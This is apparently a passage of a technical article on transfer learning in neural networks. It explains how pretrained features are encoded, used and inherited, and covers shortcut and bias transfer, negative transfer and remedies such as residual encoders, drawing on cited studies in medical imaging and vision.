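# Transferred features in transfer learning: why pretrained representations can behave unexpectedly on new tasks, and how far attribution can explain them

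## What is transferred and what counts as unexpected behaviour

Transfer learning takes a neural network trained on one task, the source task, and adapts it to another, the target task. It is used mostly because labelled examples for a new task are often scarce and expensive, especially in medicine, and a network that already turns images or sentences into informative numbers needs fewer of them. Bozinovski and Fulgosi wrote about transfer in neural-network training as early as 1976. Today the starting point is often a foundation model, which *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model whose pretraining was broad enough to support reuse across many later tasks.

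The person who adapts a pretrained model often had no part in training it. The adapted model may succeed, fail or react in ways that nothing in the new task or the new training data would suggest. Explaining this behaviour requires a fairly exact account of what the adapted model inherits from the pretrained one.

### How a network is reused

Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs. A second engineer, who wants to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, takes that network, replaces its last layer and trains the new layer on labelled scenes. Mohamud and Brink (2025) use this pair of tasks in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* to ask how much of the second engineer's success is luck.

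The part that stays is the backbone. For each photograph x it computes a list of numbers, perhaps 512 of them, and this list is the representation. The new last layer is the head, which combines those numbers into a score for "indoor" and a score for "outdoor". The adapted model is therefore

head(backbone(x))

and what passes from one engineer to the other is, literally, a file of weights. The animal photographs, their labels and the old head all stay behind. Whatever the source task contributes to the new model has to come through the backbone.

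There are two standard ways to adapt a pretrained backbone. In linear probing, the engineer freezes the backbone and trains only a linear head, which computes Wh + c from the representation h, where W and c are the trained parameters. In full fine-tuning, the engineer trains all the weights, starting the backbone from its pretrained values. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a common sequence that uses both, in which engineers pretrain the backbone, train a new head on it, and then unfreeze everything. Many other methods train a small set of weights. Of the 705 medical-imaging studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 219 used such restricted updates, 118 used full fine-tuning, and 61 trained something on top of a frozen model. The last figure understates how common that practice is, because fitting a head did not by itself qualify a study for the review.

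Pretraining usually helps, so people expect it to. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with only 30 target images. A network trained from scratch reached 63.6% accuracy, a new head on a frozen backbone 69.5%, and a fine-tuned network 76.7%.

Linear probing measures how much of the needed information a linear head can access, while fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the weights are, so the two can rank pretraining methods differently. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (Major, Razmadze and Shavit, 2026), one pretraining method had the best mean accuracy on five of nine classification datasets under linear probing but on only two after fine-tuning. A claim that a backbone transfers well is therefore incomplete unless it names the adaptation method.

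### Two meanings of "feature"

Papers on transfer use the word "feature" for two things. An input feature is a property of the input, such as a patch of pixels, a word, or the lawn behind a dog. An internal feature, the only kind transferred with the weights, is a unit or direction inside the network that responds to such a property. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in the representation. For example, a combination of the 512 numbers that rises whenever a photograph contains grass is an internal feature.

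Transferred features are hard to interpret because, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the numbers in the layer before the prediction have no readable meaning, so nobody can tell by inspecting them whether a given kind of information is there. Researchers therefore use linear probes to test for it. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier to predict a property from the representation, such as the patient's sex or the make of the scanner, and test the classifier on new inputs. The procedure is the same as linear probing for a target task, but the purpose is to diagnose what the representation contains.

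A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in some dataset but isn't part of what the task is about. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task, which transfer changes. If the dogs in the source photographs mostly stand on grass, then grass predicts "dog", and the network may come to depend on it, although a dog on a sofa is still a dog. When the network is reused to tell outdoor scenes from indoor ones, grass becomes good evidence that a scene is outdoors, and the features for ears and muzzles become spurious.

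### Encoded, used and relevant

A feature is encoded if it can be recovered from the representation, used if changing it changes the prediction, and relevant if the target task depends on it. Encoding depends only on the backbone, while use also depends on the head. Relevance is a property of the task, so measurements of the network cannot establish it without outside knowledge.

A toy example shows the difference between what a representation encodes, what a head uses and what is relevant to the task. Suppose a tissue slide is represented by two numbers: t, which rises with the amount of tumour, and s, which is 1 for slides from scanner A and 0 for slides from scanner B. A head that computes 3t + 0s ignores the scanner, although a probe could identify it perfectly from s. If most of the tumour slides in the target training data came from scanner A, training might instead produce a head that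 computes 2t + 1.5s. A healthy slide from scanner A (t = 0) would then score as high as a slide from scanner B with t = 0.75. The backbone is identical in both cases, but only the second head uses the scanner, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Real representations carry this kind of information. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed frozen brain-MRI models for the site that produced each scan, a label that mixes the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored about 0.95 on the deepest layer of a model pretrained on brain scans. It did just as well on an untrained copy of the network with random weights, and about as well on the raw image shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values, so the site information was already in the scans and remained decodable after passing through the network. The high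 score therefore does not show that the information came from pretraining, or that any prediction uses it.

To test whether a model uses a feature, one has to change something and see whether the predictions change. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, did this with six frozen pathology models by varying the correlation between hospital centre and diagnosis in the target training data, while keeping the two uncorrelated in the test data. Accuracy generally fell as the training correlation rose, so the layers trained on top of the backbones had come to depend on the centre, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Two of the six models were robust on one breast-cancer dataset even at high correlations. *HERO* (2026), which presents another pathology model, warns that any downstream model inherits the centre, scanner or stain information that a foundation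 model stores. That seems right about what information is available to the downstream model, but how much it affects predictions also depends on the data used to train the head.

The strength of a feature's encoding also doesn't determine how much a prediction depends on it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both for 24 patient characteristics using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes recovered the patient's sex at 0.942, yet removing its linear trace from the representation lowered the score for disease detection by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the detection score the most, by 0.018. Because they trained a new head after each removal, a drop near zero shows that a head can do without the characteristic, but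 the original head may still have used it. A physician would need to judge whether heart failure is a relevant clue to a condition such as fluid around the lungs.

Glocker and colleagues treat a successful probe as a necessary but not sufficient condition for use, which implies that a failed probe rules use out. This is reasonable for a linear head, because the head and the probe work from the same numbers in the same way. It is less safe deeper inside a network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of image models that count objects, some parts of the representation could flip the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count from them. Later layers can evidently use information in a form that a simple probe misses.

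### Four kinds of surprise

With these terms in place, the unexpected behaviour of adapted networks falls into four kinds, each of which violates a different expectation.

- The network does well on a target task that seems to have nothing to do with the source task. This violates the expectation that a network retains only what its original task required.
- The network reacts to something absent from the target training data, as when a dog on the carpet pushes a living-room photograph towards "outdoor" although the training scenes contained no animals. The expectation here was that the target data determine what the new model responds to; where the sensitivity comes from the source task, the name for it is bias transfer.
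- The network ends up less accurate than one trained from scratch, which is negative transfer. People expect a pretrained start to be useless at worst.
- Retraining on a narrow task changes the network's behaviour far outside that task. This violates the expectation that training acts locally, on the kind of input in the new examples.

Success on an unrelated task is easy to overrate if it is compared with chance rather than with the performance of a network with random weights. Glocker and colleagues put a new head on a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, depending on the group. The pretraining used no medical images. But a backbone with random weights already gave 0.67 to 0.75, so more than half of the margin over chance required no learned features. In some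 cases, it is doubtful that features are what transfers. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026), pretraining on random pixels shortened a network's later training to memorise arbitrary labels, although the two tasks shared no evident features.

A single internal feature that responds to both grass and dogs would be enough to explain the dog on the carpet. A new head would give the feature weight because it responds to grass, and training scenes without dogs would not correct this. The same thing can happen whether the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned.

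Negative transfer also needs a stated comparison. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, use the term where knowledge from the source reduces performance on the target, and *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) ties it to a particular source dataset, target dataset and transfer algorithm. Major and colleagues make the comparison concrete with a transfer gain,

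gain = M(pretrained) − M(control)

where M is any score on which higher is better. For fine-tuning, the control is the same architecture trained from random weights with the same budget, and a gain below zero is negative transfer. In their experiments on forecasting, training from scratch beat the fine-tuned backbones in over 90% of runs. In classification, fine-tuned backbones from the same pretraining methods won 67% of the comparisons. Negative transfer is thus a fact about a pairing of source and target under some method of adaptation, and it would be a mistake to read it as a defect of the backbone.

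Whether retraining on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour broadly depends on which weights the training can alter. Linear probing trains a new head and leaves the backbone unchanged, so reattaching the old head restores the original outputs exactly. Full fine-tuning also changes the backbone, so reattaching the old head may not restore them. Phuntsho and colleagues note that updating more weights can correct a deeper mismatch with the new domain, but also makes features that were useful elsewhere more vulnerable to distortion when the training set is small or uniform. *When Adaptation Hurts* (2026) raises the same concern about medical image segmentation, where fine-tuning can improve results on the target data but reduce the model's ability to generalise.

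An attribution map scores each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph, by how much it contributed to one output of the model. People use these maps on transferred models to check whether a prediction rests on parts of the input that are relevant to the target task. In *HERO*, the equivalent question for a pathologist is which regions of tissue drove the prediction and whether they make biological sense.

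## How the source task decides which features are available

People who train a backbone rarely have the target task in mind, so a feature that later proves useful must be there for another reason. It may have helped with the source task, or it may be left over from the random initial weights. Mohamud and Brink study these possibilities with two tasks whose correlation they can set. One engineer, Alice, trains a network on cats and dogs, and another, Bob, reuses it for indoor and outdoor scenes.

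### A feature inherited by luck

Their smallest example describes each photograph by two numbers. The first, x₁, is high for dogs and low for cats, and the second, x₂, is high outdoors and low indoors. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. Alice's label depends only on x₁ and Bob's only on x₂:

P(dog) = σ(x₁), P(outdoor) = σ(x₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Alice fits the weights w₁ and w₂ in σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) that favours small weights. She then freezes them. Bob receives the single number w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and can only rescale it.

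When ρ = 0, Alice's weight on x₂ is zero and Bob can do no better than guess. As ρ approaches 1, her two weights become equal, and as it approaches −1, they become equal and opposite. Alice has then learned an outdoor feature that Bob needs, without any outdoor labels.

The reason is slightly different from what one might expect. Once x₁ is known, x₂ tells Alice nothing more about her label, so with unlimited data and no penalty she would put no weight on x₂ at any correlation short of ±1. It is the penalty that moves weight across, because two weights of 0.5 cost half as much as a single weight of 1. If squared error replaces the logistic loss, the ratio has a simple form:

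w₂/w₁ = λρ / (1 + λ − ρ²)

With λ = 0.1, this is 0.06 at ρ = 0.5, 0.31 at ρ = 0.9, and 1 at ρ = 1.

Alice's feature would correlate strongly with the one Bob wants even if w₂ were zero. At ρ = 0.9, x₁ alone has a correlation of 0.9 with Bob's feature, and Alice's mixture of x₁ and x₂ raises this only to 0.94. Bob's head is therefore using a dog feature as a stand-in for an outdoor feature. It will do well on test photographs with the same correlation, so its accuracy there will not reveal the substitution, but it will fail on photographs of dogs indoors.

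A negative correlation serves Bob just as well, provided he refits his one parameter so that its sign can flip. Without refitting, his accuracy falls below that of a random guess. The correlation can also be very weak if many features share it. Suppose each task depends on the sum of k features and every pair of features has correlation ρ > 0. The correlation between the two sums is then

ρk / (1 − ρ + ρk)

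which for ρ = 0.05 is 0.05 with one feature per task but 0.84 with a hundred. Photographs have thousands of pixels that vary together, so two tasks that seem unrelated may still be far from independent.

### Joined digits

In the linear model, zero correlation means nothing useful transfers. To test whether this holds in deeper networks, Mohamud and Brink built images by joining two digits side by side. Each half came from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or SVHN (photographed house numbers). Alice trained on the whole image with the left digit as the label, and Bob then trained a new head with the right digit as the label.

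A parameter β sets the relation between the two labels. With probability β the right digit has the same label as the left one, and otherwise the generator draws it at random. For any given digit, say 7, the chance that both halves show it is

β/10 + (1 − β)/100 = (1 + 9β)/100

Subtracting the 1/100 expected from independent draws leaves a covariance of 9β/100. The variance of "this half shows a 7" is 9/100, so the correlation is β.

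They tried a fully connected network, which flattens the image into 6,144 numbers and passes them through hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, and a convolutional network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. With both, Bob's accuracy rose steadily with β. At β = 0, it was well above the 10% expected by chance for ten digits. At low correlations, his accuracy was higher with the convolutional network.

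In the fully connected network, transfer is explained by Alice's random starting weights, some of which still carried information about the right half of the image after training. To test this, Mohamud and Brink started all the weights attached to the right half at zero. Bob still reached about 49% when both digits were handwritten and 69% when only Bob's was, against 19% to 20% when Bob's digits were house numbers. These figures are close to those from the random start, and Mohamud and Brink attribute the remaining accuracy to small disturbances of the zero weights during training. Bob's accuracy at zero correlation thus seems to depend mainly on how easy Bob's digits are to read. In the convolutional network, features also transfer because the same filters are applied everywhere in the image, so a stroke detector that Alice uses on the left also operates on the right. As with Glocker and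 colleagues' chest X-rays, though, some of the accuracy above chance may require no learned features.

Alice's own accuracy shows the effect of the source labels. With house numbers on the left and handwritten digits on the right, her fully connected network scored 77.7% at β = 0 and 98.4% at β = 1. At full correlation, the clean digit on the right is enough to predict the label, and a network trained on such data will come to depend on it. Attribution maps for the convolutional networks show the same pattern, as Alice's network makes almost no use of the right half at β = 0 but uses it at β = 1.

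Bob can also retrain some of the hidden layers. This improved his accuracy most when β was low. Mohamud and Brink conjecture from this pattern that if retraining only the last layers gives poor results, the tasks are probably weakly correlated.

The researchers then moved to real photographs. Alice trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on 20,000 pictures of dogs and cats and reached about 94% accuracy. Bob had four small tasks. The researchers expected two of them, camel against bed and cattle against bed, to correlate with Alice's task, since people photograph dogs, camels and cattle mostly outdoors and cats and beds mostly indoors. They expected little correlation for coffee against coin and coffee against bread. Even when Bob kept Alice's head unchanged and used her two outputs for his two classes, accuracy was high on the camel and cattle tasks and slightly worse than chance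 on the coffee tasks. A new head improved accuracy on all four tasks, and most on the coffee tasks.

This result is consistent with the background explanation but doesn't establish it. Camels also look more like dogs than beds do, so Alice's features for legs and muzzles could have produced the result without background features. Distinguishing the two explanations would require photographs of camels indoors or beds outdoors.

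### How much of the benefit is feature reuse

So far we have assumed that transfer works because the target task reuses source features. Researchers have been testing this since 2014, and their conclusions have changed several times.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. As a control, they did the same with the first n layers of the B network, whose features were learned for that task.

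The first two layers, which detect edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly. Freezing more layers lowered accuracy, but in the middle of the network much of the drop also appeared in the control. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and retraining only the upper layers did not restore that fit. The features' specialisation to task A accounted for most of the loss only at layers six and seven. This complicates the diagnostic Mohamud and Brink propose, because a network split in the middle can do badly even when the source and target tasks are identical.

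Features also transferred less well between more distant tasks. With every layer but the head frozen, accuracy dropped about 8% when the classes were split at random and 25% when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones. Features from the distant task were still much better than random filters, which gave near-chance accuracy from the third layer on. When Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned the copied layers instead of freezing them, the network beat one trained on B from scratch by 1.6% on average. Starting from layers trained on B and training for the same extra time gave no such gain.

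Medical imaging was a harder test, since an X-ray has little in common with a photograph of a dog. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random ones, using about 250,000 retinal photographs. Pretraining raised the AUROC of ResNet-50, a larger relative of Alice's network, from 96.4% to 96.7%. A network a twentieth of the size scored 95.8% either way. With only 5,000 images, ResNet-50 gained more, from 92.2% to 94.6%, but smaller networks again gained little.

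The researchers then removed the learned features but kept the scale of the weights. For each layer, they drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones. Networks that started from these weights trained faster than those with an ordinary random start. With 10,000 retinal images, the final scores were 93.3% from the ordinary start, 94.4% from the rescaled one and 94.8% from the pretrained weights, so nearly three quarters of the gain in this case required no source features. The feature reuse they found was mostly in the lowest two layers or blocks of layers.

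In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang tested feature reuse by cutting the target images into blocks and shuffling them. The smallest blocks were single pixels. Shuffling these removes every shape and leaves only the collection of pixel values, which they call low-level statistics. On photographs and clip art, the advantage of pretrained weights in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if features were the cause. On simple line drawings it did not shrink in this way. In all these cases, pretrained networks still trained quickly on shuffled images, while randomly initialized networks slowed down drastically. They concluded that feature reuse and low-level statistics both contribute, and that the statistics matter most for speed.

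Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, showed that earlier evidence that feature reuse was overrated came from an unrepresentative part of the field. By 2020, that evidence had made a respectable case, at least for medical images. Using five medical datasets and four architectures, they repeated the comparison of an ordinary random start, random weights with pretrained statistics, and the pretrained weights. The table gives part of their results for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer. Higher scores are better, but the datasets use different metrics, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

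| Target images | Network | Random start | Statistics only | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, about 3,700 | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Skin, about 25,000 | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest X-ray, about 224,000 | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
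| Lymph-node tissue, about 328,000 | DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

For ResNet-50 on the two largest datasets, pretraining adds very little, and on the tissue images the weight statistics account for nearly all of the gain. Raghu and colleagues had studied this situation. On the small datasets, the statistics add little or nothing and the actual weights add a great deal. The transformer depends on the pretrained weights on every dataset. It may have more to gain from a source task because it has to learn from data that nearby pixels belong together, an assumption built into convolutional networks.

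Even when the pretrained weights are known to matter, it is unclear what about them helps. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and its attention maps determine which patches pass information to which. All its other operations work on one patch at a time. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave a new network only the attention maps of a pretrained one, and it had to learn everything else from random weights. It reached 85.1% on ImageNet, compared with 83.0% from scratch and 85.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. When they used the pretrained maps as training targets instead of copying them, the new network matched fine-tuning at 85.7%. This suggests that it did not need the pretrained network's features. However, pretraining and the target task used the same images, and attention transfer did worse than fine-tuning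 when the test images came from a different distribution.

The result depends on the pretrained model. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from 11 families. Seven families behaved as Li and colleagues had reported. The other four, including the widely used CLIP and DINOv2, did worse than training from scratch, by up to 5.1 points. The receiving network lacked certain components of the original architecture, such as a learned rescaling of each layer's output. Adding these components with random initial values reversed the failure in all four families, although the same components lowered accuracy when training from scratch. Transferring only the weights of the layers that process each patch separately also helped all three models tested, by 3.9 to 11.7 points, so the benefits of pretraining do not come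 from attention alone.

This resembles the adapted layers that Yosinski and colleagues described. What part of a network contributes depends on the parts around it, so a transferred part can become useless or even harmful when those other parts change.

Pretraining can help even when the source data has no meaningful features. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) first trained vision transformers on strings of abstract symbols generated by formal grammars, which have no two-dimensional structure. The models then learned faster on images and reached better final results. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports the same kind of benefit for language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters when similar abstract data made up the first 0.1% to 0.3% of training. Nothing in such data resembles a dog or a lawn, so whatever transfers must be more general, perhaps a way of moving and combining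 information.

Pretraining can improve a model's abilities as well as speed up its training. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) found that brief training on an abstract memory task made small language models better at questions that require several steps of reasoning. This gain did not simply follow from better text prediction.

Feature reuse explains most of the benefit of pretraining when the target dataset is small or the network is a transformer, but rather little when a convolutional network has plenty of target data that differs from the source data. So success on an unrelated target task is weak evidence that the source and target tasks share features.

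### When inherited weights do harm

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* that, even when the source task supplies nothing useful, training a simple network on the target task can fail to overwrite what was transferred, leaving the network worse off than if it had been trained from scratch. They also use their model to identify where the harm comes from.

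Every image in the model consists of two patches. One contains the signal and the other random noise, and the label y is +1 or −1. The signal is

y(u + v₁) in the source task and y(u + v₂) in the target task.

The two tasks share the signal vector u. The vectors v₁ and v₂, both perpendicular to u, are specific to the source and target tasks respectively. The noise has standard deviation s₁ in the source task and s₂ in the target task. A two-layer convolutional network first trains on N₁ source images. A new network of the same kind then inherits a fraction α of its filters, starts the rest at random values, and trains all of them on N₂ target images.

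Source training lengthens an inherited filter w along u, along v₁, and along the noise in the source images it memorised. On a target image, the filter's response to the signal patch grows with its component along u. Its response to the noise patch is random, with standard deviation s₂ times the length of the part of w orthogonal to u and v₂. The filter brings more signal than noise when u is strong, but when u is weak, it is long in directions that respond only to noise in the target task.

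The bound on the test error makes the same trade visible. Up to constants, and provided R is large enough, the error is at most exp(−R), where

R = [(αN₁‖u‖²/s₁²)² + (N₂‖u + v₂‖²/s₂²)²] / [d(α²N₁s₂²/s₁² + N₂)]

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, which measures the strength of the shared signal, and d is the number of values in a patch. Setting α = 0 gives the bound for training from scratch. The inherited filters add one term to the numerator, which depends on u, and one to the denominator, which does not. If u = 0, only the second remains, and transfer shrinks R by the factor

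N₂ / (N₂ + α²N₁s₂²/s₁²)

With 1,000 source images, 100 target images, equal noise and half the filters inherited, the factor is 100/350, or about 0.29. A larger or cleaner source dataset makes it even smaller. The theory therefore implies, counterintuitively, that a better-trained source network can be a worse starting point, because its weights are larger.

Only testing on new data can show whether transfer has hurt the network. In the theorem, the training loss falls arbitrarily close to zero with or without transfer, because a network with so many parameters can fit 100 target images while leaving most of the inherited weights in place.

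Yuan and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations. They varied the strength of u while keeping that of u + v₂ fixed, so that the target task itself never became easier, and found that at u = 0 the network with inherited filters did worse than the one trained from scratch. Their experiments on real images show only cases where transfer helped. On two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a ResNet-34 scored 90.8% from scratch, 94.2% with weights from a source network trained on four other classes, and 97.2% when the source had eight. Classes from the same collection of photographs share much of their signal, so the theory predicts a gain here. The evidence that oversized weights cause negative transfer in practical networks remains indirect, and the theory covers only two-layer networks and a random choice of filters.

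Inherited weights can also be too small. Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, analyse source models with more parameters than training examples. Such a model can assign weight only within the space its examples span, so on average its weights equal the true weights multiplied by the ratio of examples to parameters. With 100 examples and 400 parameters, they average a quarter of their true size. Multiplying them by a correction factor improves transfer, especially when the target model uses several pretrained models.

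### Adding a trainable encoder beside the frozen features

A frozen backbone cannot supply a feature that it doesn't compute. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, propose a simple remedy, which they call REFINE. They keep the frozen representation f(x) and train a second, smaller encoder h(x) on the target data. A head then receives both:

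prediction = head(f(x), h(x))

In one experiment, the trainable part had about 5% as many parameters as the frozen network. If the frozen network's output f(x) contains what the target task needs, the trainable network h has little left to learn. If f(x) is useless, the head can set its weight to zero and h can learn the task from the raw input.

Their guarantee makes this precise for regression with squared error. Let n be the number of target examples, p the length of f(x), d the dimension of the input, and q a measure of how smooth the true function is. Let r measure the size and roughness of what remains after the best linear prediction from f(x). When h has a capacity suited to r, the expected error above the unavoidable minimum is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

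r^(2d/(2q+d)) · n^(−2q/(2q+d)) + p/n

The first term is the error from learning the remainder, and the second is the error from fitting a linear head. If the representation is perfect, r is 0 and only p/n is left, which falls quickly as n grows. If the representation is poor, the first term dominates and shrinks at the rate known for training from scratch. For a broad class of target functions, REFINE's error therefore falls at least as fast as that of the better of training from scratch and linear probing. The guarantee covers only this rate, so REFINE can still do worse by a constant factor on any particular dataset.

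Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on a range of image and text tasks. In the last two rows below, the source and target were both CIFAR-10, but some of the source labels were wrong.

| Source and target | No transfer | Linear probe | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 38.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 (photographs) | 48.7% | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| USPS to MNIST (handwritten digits) | 62.1% | 67.0% | 70.0% |
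| Book reviews to kitchen reviews | 71.7% | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| 40% of source labels flipped | 56.1% | 65.5% | 66.2% |
| 80% of source labels flipped | 56.6% | 19.5% | 56.6% |

In the last row, where most of the source labels were wrong, the linear probe reached only 19.5%. REFINE recovered the whole loss but did not improve on training without transfer. It was not meant to, since the source had almost nothing useful to transfer. With 40% wrong labels, the frozen features were still good enough for the probe to beat training without transfer by more than nine points.

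The first row does not fully support the paper's title. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 in a hundred finer classes, yet a linear probe on frozen CIFAR-100 features scored 17.7 points below no transfer. REFINE narrowed the gap to 2.2 points, so by the usual definition some negative transfer remained. Some of the other differences are also small. On the kitchen reviews, REFINE's one-point lead over no transfer is smaller than the variation between runs.

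REFINE adds features without removing any, so the head can still use a spurious feature in the frozen representation. Protecting against lower accuracy therefore does not ensure protection against bias transfer.

The remedy is most convincing where the source could not have supplied the missing feature. scGPT, a foundation model for single cells, was trained on gene activity in cells separated from their tissue, so it never received their positions. Xu and colleagues used it to assign cells from a human lymph node to anatomical regions, a task for which position is relevant. With 1,000 labelled cells, methods that used only scGPT's features had F1 scores of 0.24 to 0.29 (F1 measures classification quality and has a maximum of 1). A network trained from scratch with access to the positions reached about 0.47. REFINE, which adds an encoder for position alongside the frozen features, reached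 about 0.52. Most of REFINE's improvement over the scGPT-only methods therefore comes from access to the cells' positions, and the remaining 0.05 comes from the pretrained features.

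## Why fine-tuning changes some features and leaves others

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, but it may never correct the model's response to something that the target inputs lack. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) explains why with a linear classifier.

### Weights that the target data cannot reach

The classifier multiplies an input x by its weights w and turns the result, the logit, into a probability σ(w·x). The label y is 0 or 1. For one target example, the gradient of the logistic loss is

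(σ(w·x) − y) x

The part in brackets is a single number, the error of the prediction, so the gradient is always a multiple of x. Each training step therefore adds some multiple of a target input to the weights, and after any number of steps

w(final) = w(source) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the target inputs and training determines the numbers c₁ to cₙ. The total change lies in the span of the target inputs, which is the set of all their weighted combinations. Along a direction perpendicular to every target input, the weights stay exactly as the source task left them.

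Suppose the source weights are (2, 3) and the second feature is 0 in every target training input. For the input (1, 0) with label 0, the classifier predicts σ(2) = 0.88, so the gradient is (0.88, 0). A step with learning rate 0.1 changes the weights to (1.91, 3). Further training can change the first weight, but the second stays at 3. If a later input has a second feature of 1, that feature raises the logit by 3, enough to raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.95. A classifier trained on the same data from zero weights would ignore the feature, but testing on inputs without the feature wouldn't show this difference.

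The unseen feature has to be zero in the target data, not just constant. If the second entry of every target input were 1, the second weight would act as an intercept and training would change it.

When there are fewer target examples than numbers in an input, fine-tuning cannot change the model along some input directions. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Salman and colleagues used several target datasets, including one of cars with 8,144 training photographs. If those photographs were 224 × 224 pixels, fine-tuning on them would leave at least 142,384 directions unchanged. Few of these directions correspond to anything a person would name. A real feature, such as the texture of grass, usually lies partly inside the span of the target examples and partly outside it, and training can correct only the part inside.

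Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the data. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay λ multiplies an otherwise untouched weight by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, the second weight after 10,000 steps is

3 × (1 − 0.000005)^10,000 ≈ 2.85

so the unseen feature keeps 95% of its effect. Faster or longer training would erase more. At a learning rate of 0.5, the same 10,000 steps would leave only about 0.25. But fine-tuning is often short and gentle. In one experiment by Salman and colleagues, with 970 target images, the settings imply a shrinkage of less than a tenth of a percent.

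The target data can also add shortcuts. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a duck classifier whose backbone responds to backgrounds and whose target photographs show mostly white ducks. Fine-tuning teaches the model to use whiteness, and if the target data never activate the background feature, the model stays sensitive to backgrounds too. It then has two shortcuts, while the pretrained model and a model trained from scratch have one each. In tests of a language model adapted to recommend films and products, the fine-tuned version did worse than both the pretrained and from-scratch models on data unlike the target training set. The paper's remedy, like REFINE, combines the pretrained model with a small network trained from scratch.

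### Where the argument weakens in deep networks

The linear example reuses the whole source classifier on the target task. Replacing the head removes the weight of 3, but the backbone can still respond to the unseen feature.

Fine-tuning is more likely to change a deep network's response to a pattern missing from the target data than the corresponding weight in a linear classifier. In a ResNet, a first-layer filter covers 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers, and a single photograph supplies thousands of such patches. These patches usually span all 147 dimensions, so training on the target task can change any part of the filter. Later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones. If a yellow square and a duck's bill activate the same units in those earlier layers, training on ducks will also change the response to yellow squares.

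Experiments also show that the linear argument overstates what survives. When Salman and colleagues planted a sensitivity in source models, less of it persisted after full fine-tuning than with a frozen backbone, and the other architectures they fine-tuned kept less of it than ResNet-18 did. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) suggests that if the new head starts with small weights, the backbone may change relatively little while the head does most of the adapting. More generally, full fine-tuning can rotate the backbone towards directions it previously missed, in which case a fixed division into reachable and unreachable directions no longer holds.

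*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compared fine-tuning updates with the original weights in a range of pretrained models and found that the updates were small and fell mostly along the directions in which the pretrained weight matrices already acted most strongly. So what fine-tuning changes in these models depends on the pretrained weights as well as the target inputs.

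### How uneven changes distort good features

The directions that fine-tuning leaves alone can also cause trouble when the pretrained features are good. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a linear network with two layers,

prediction = v · (Bx)

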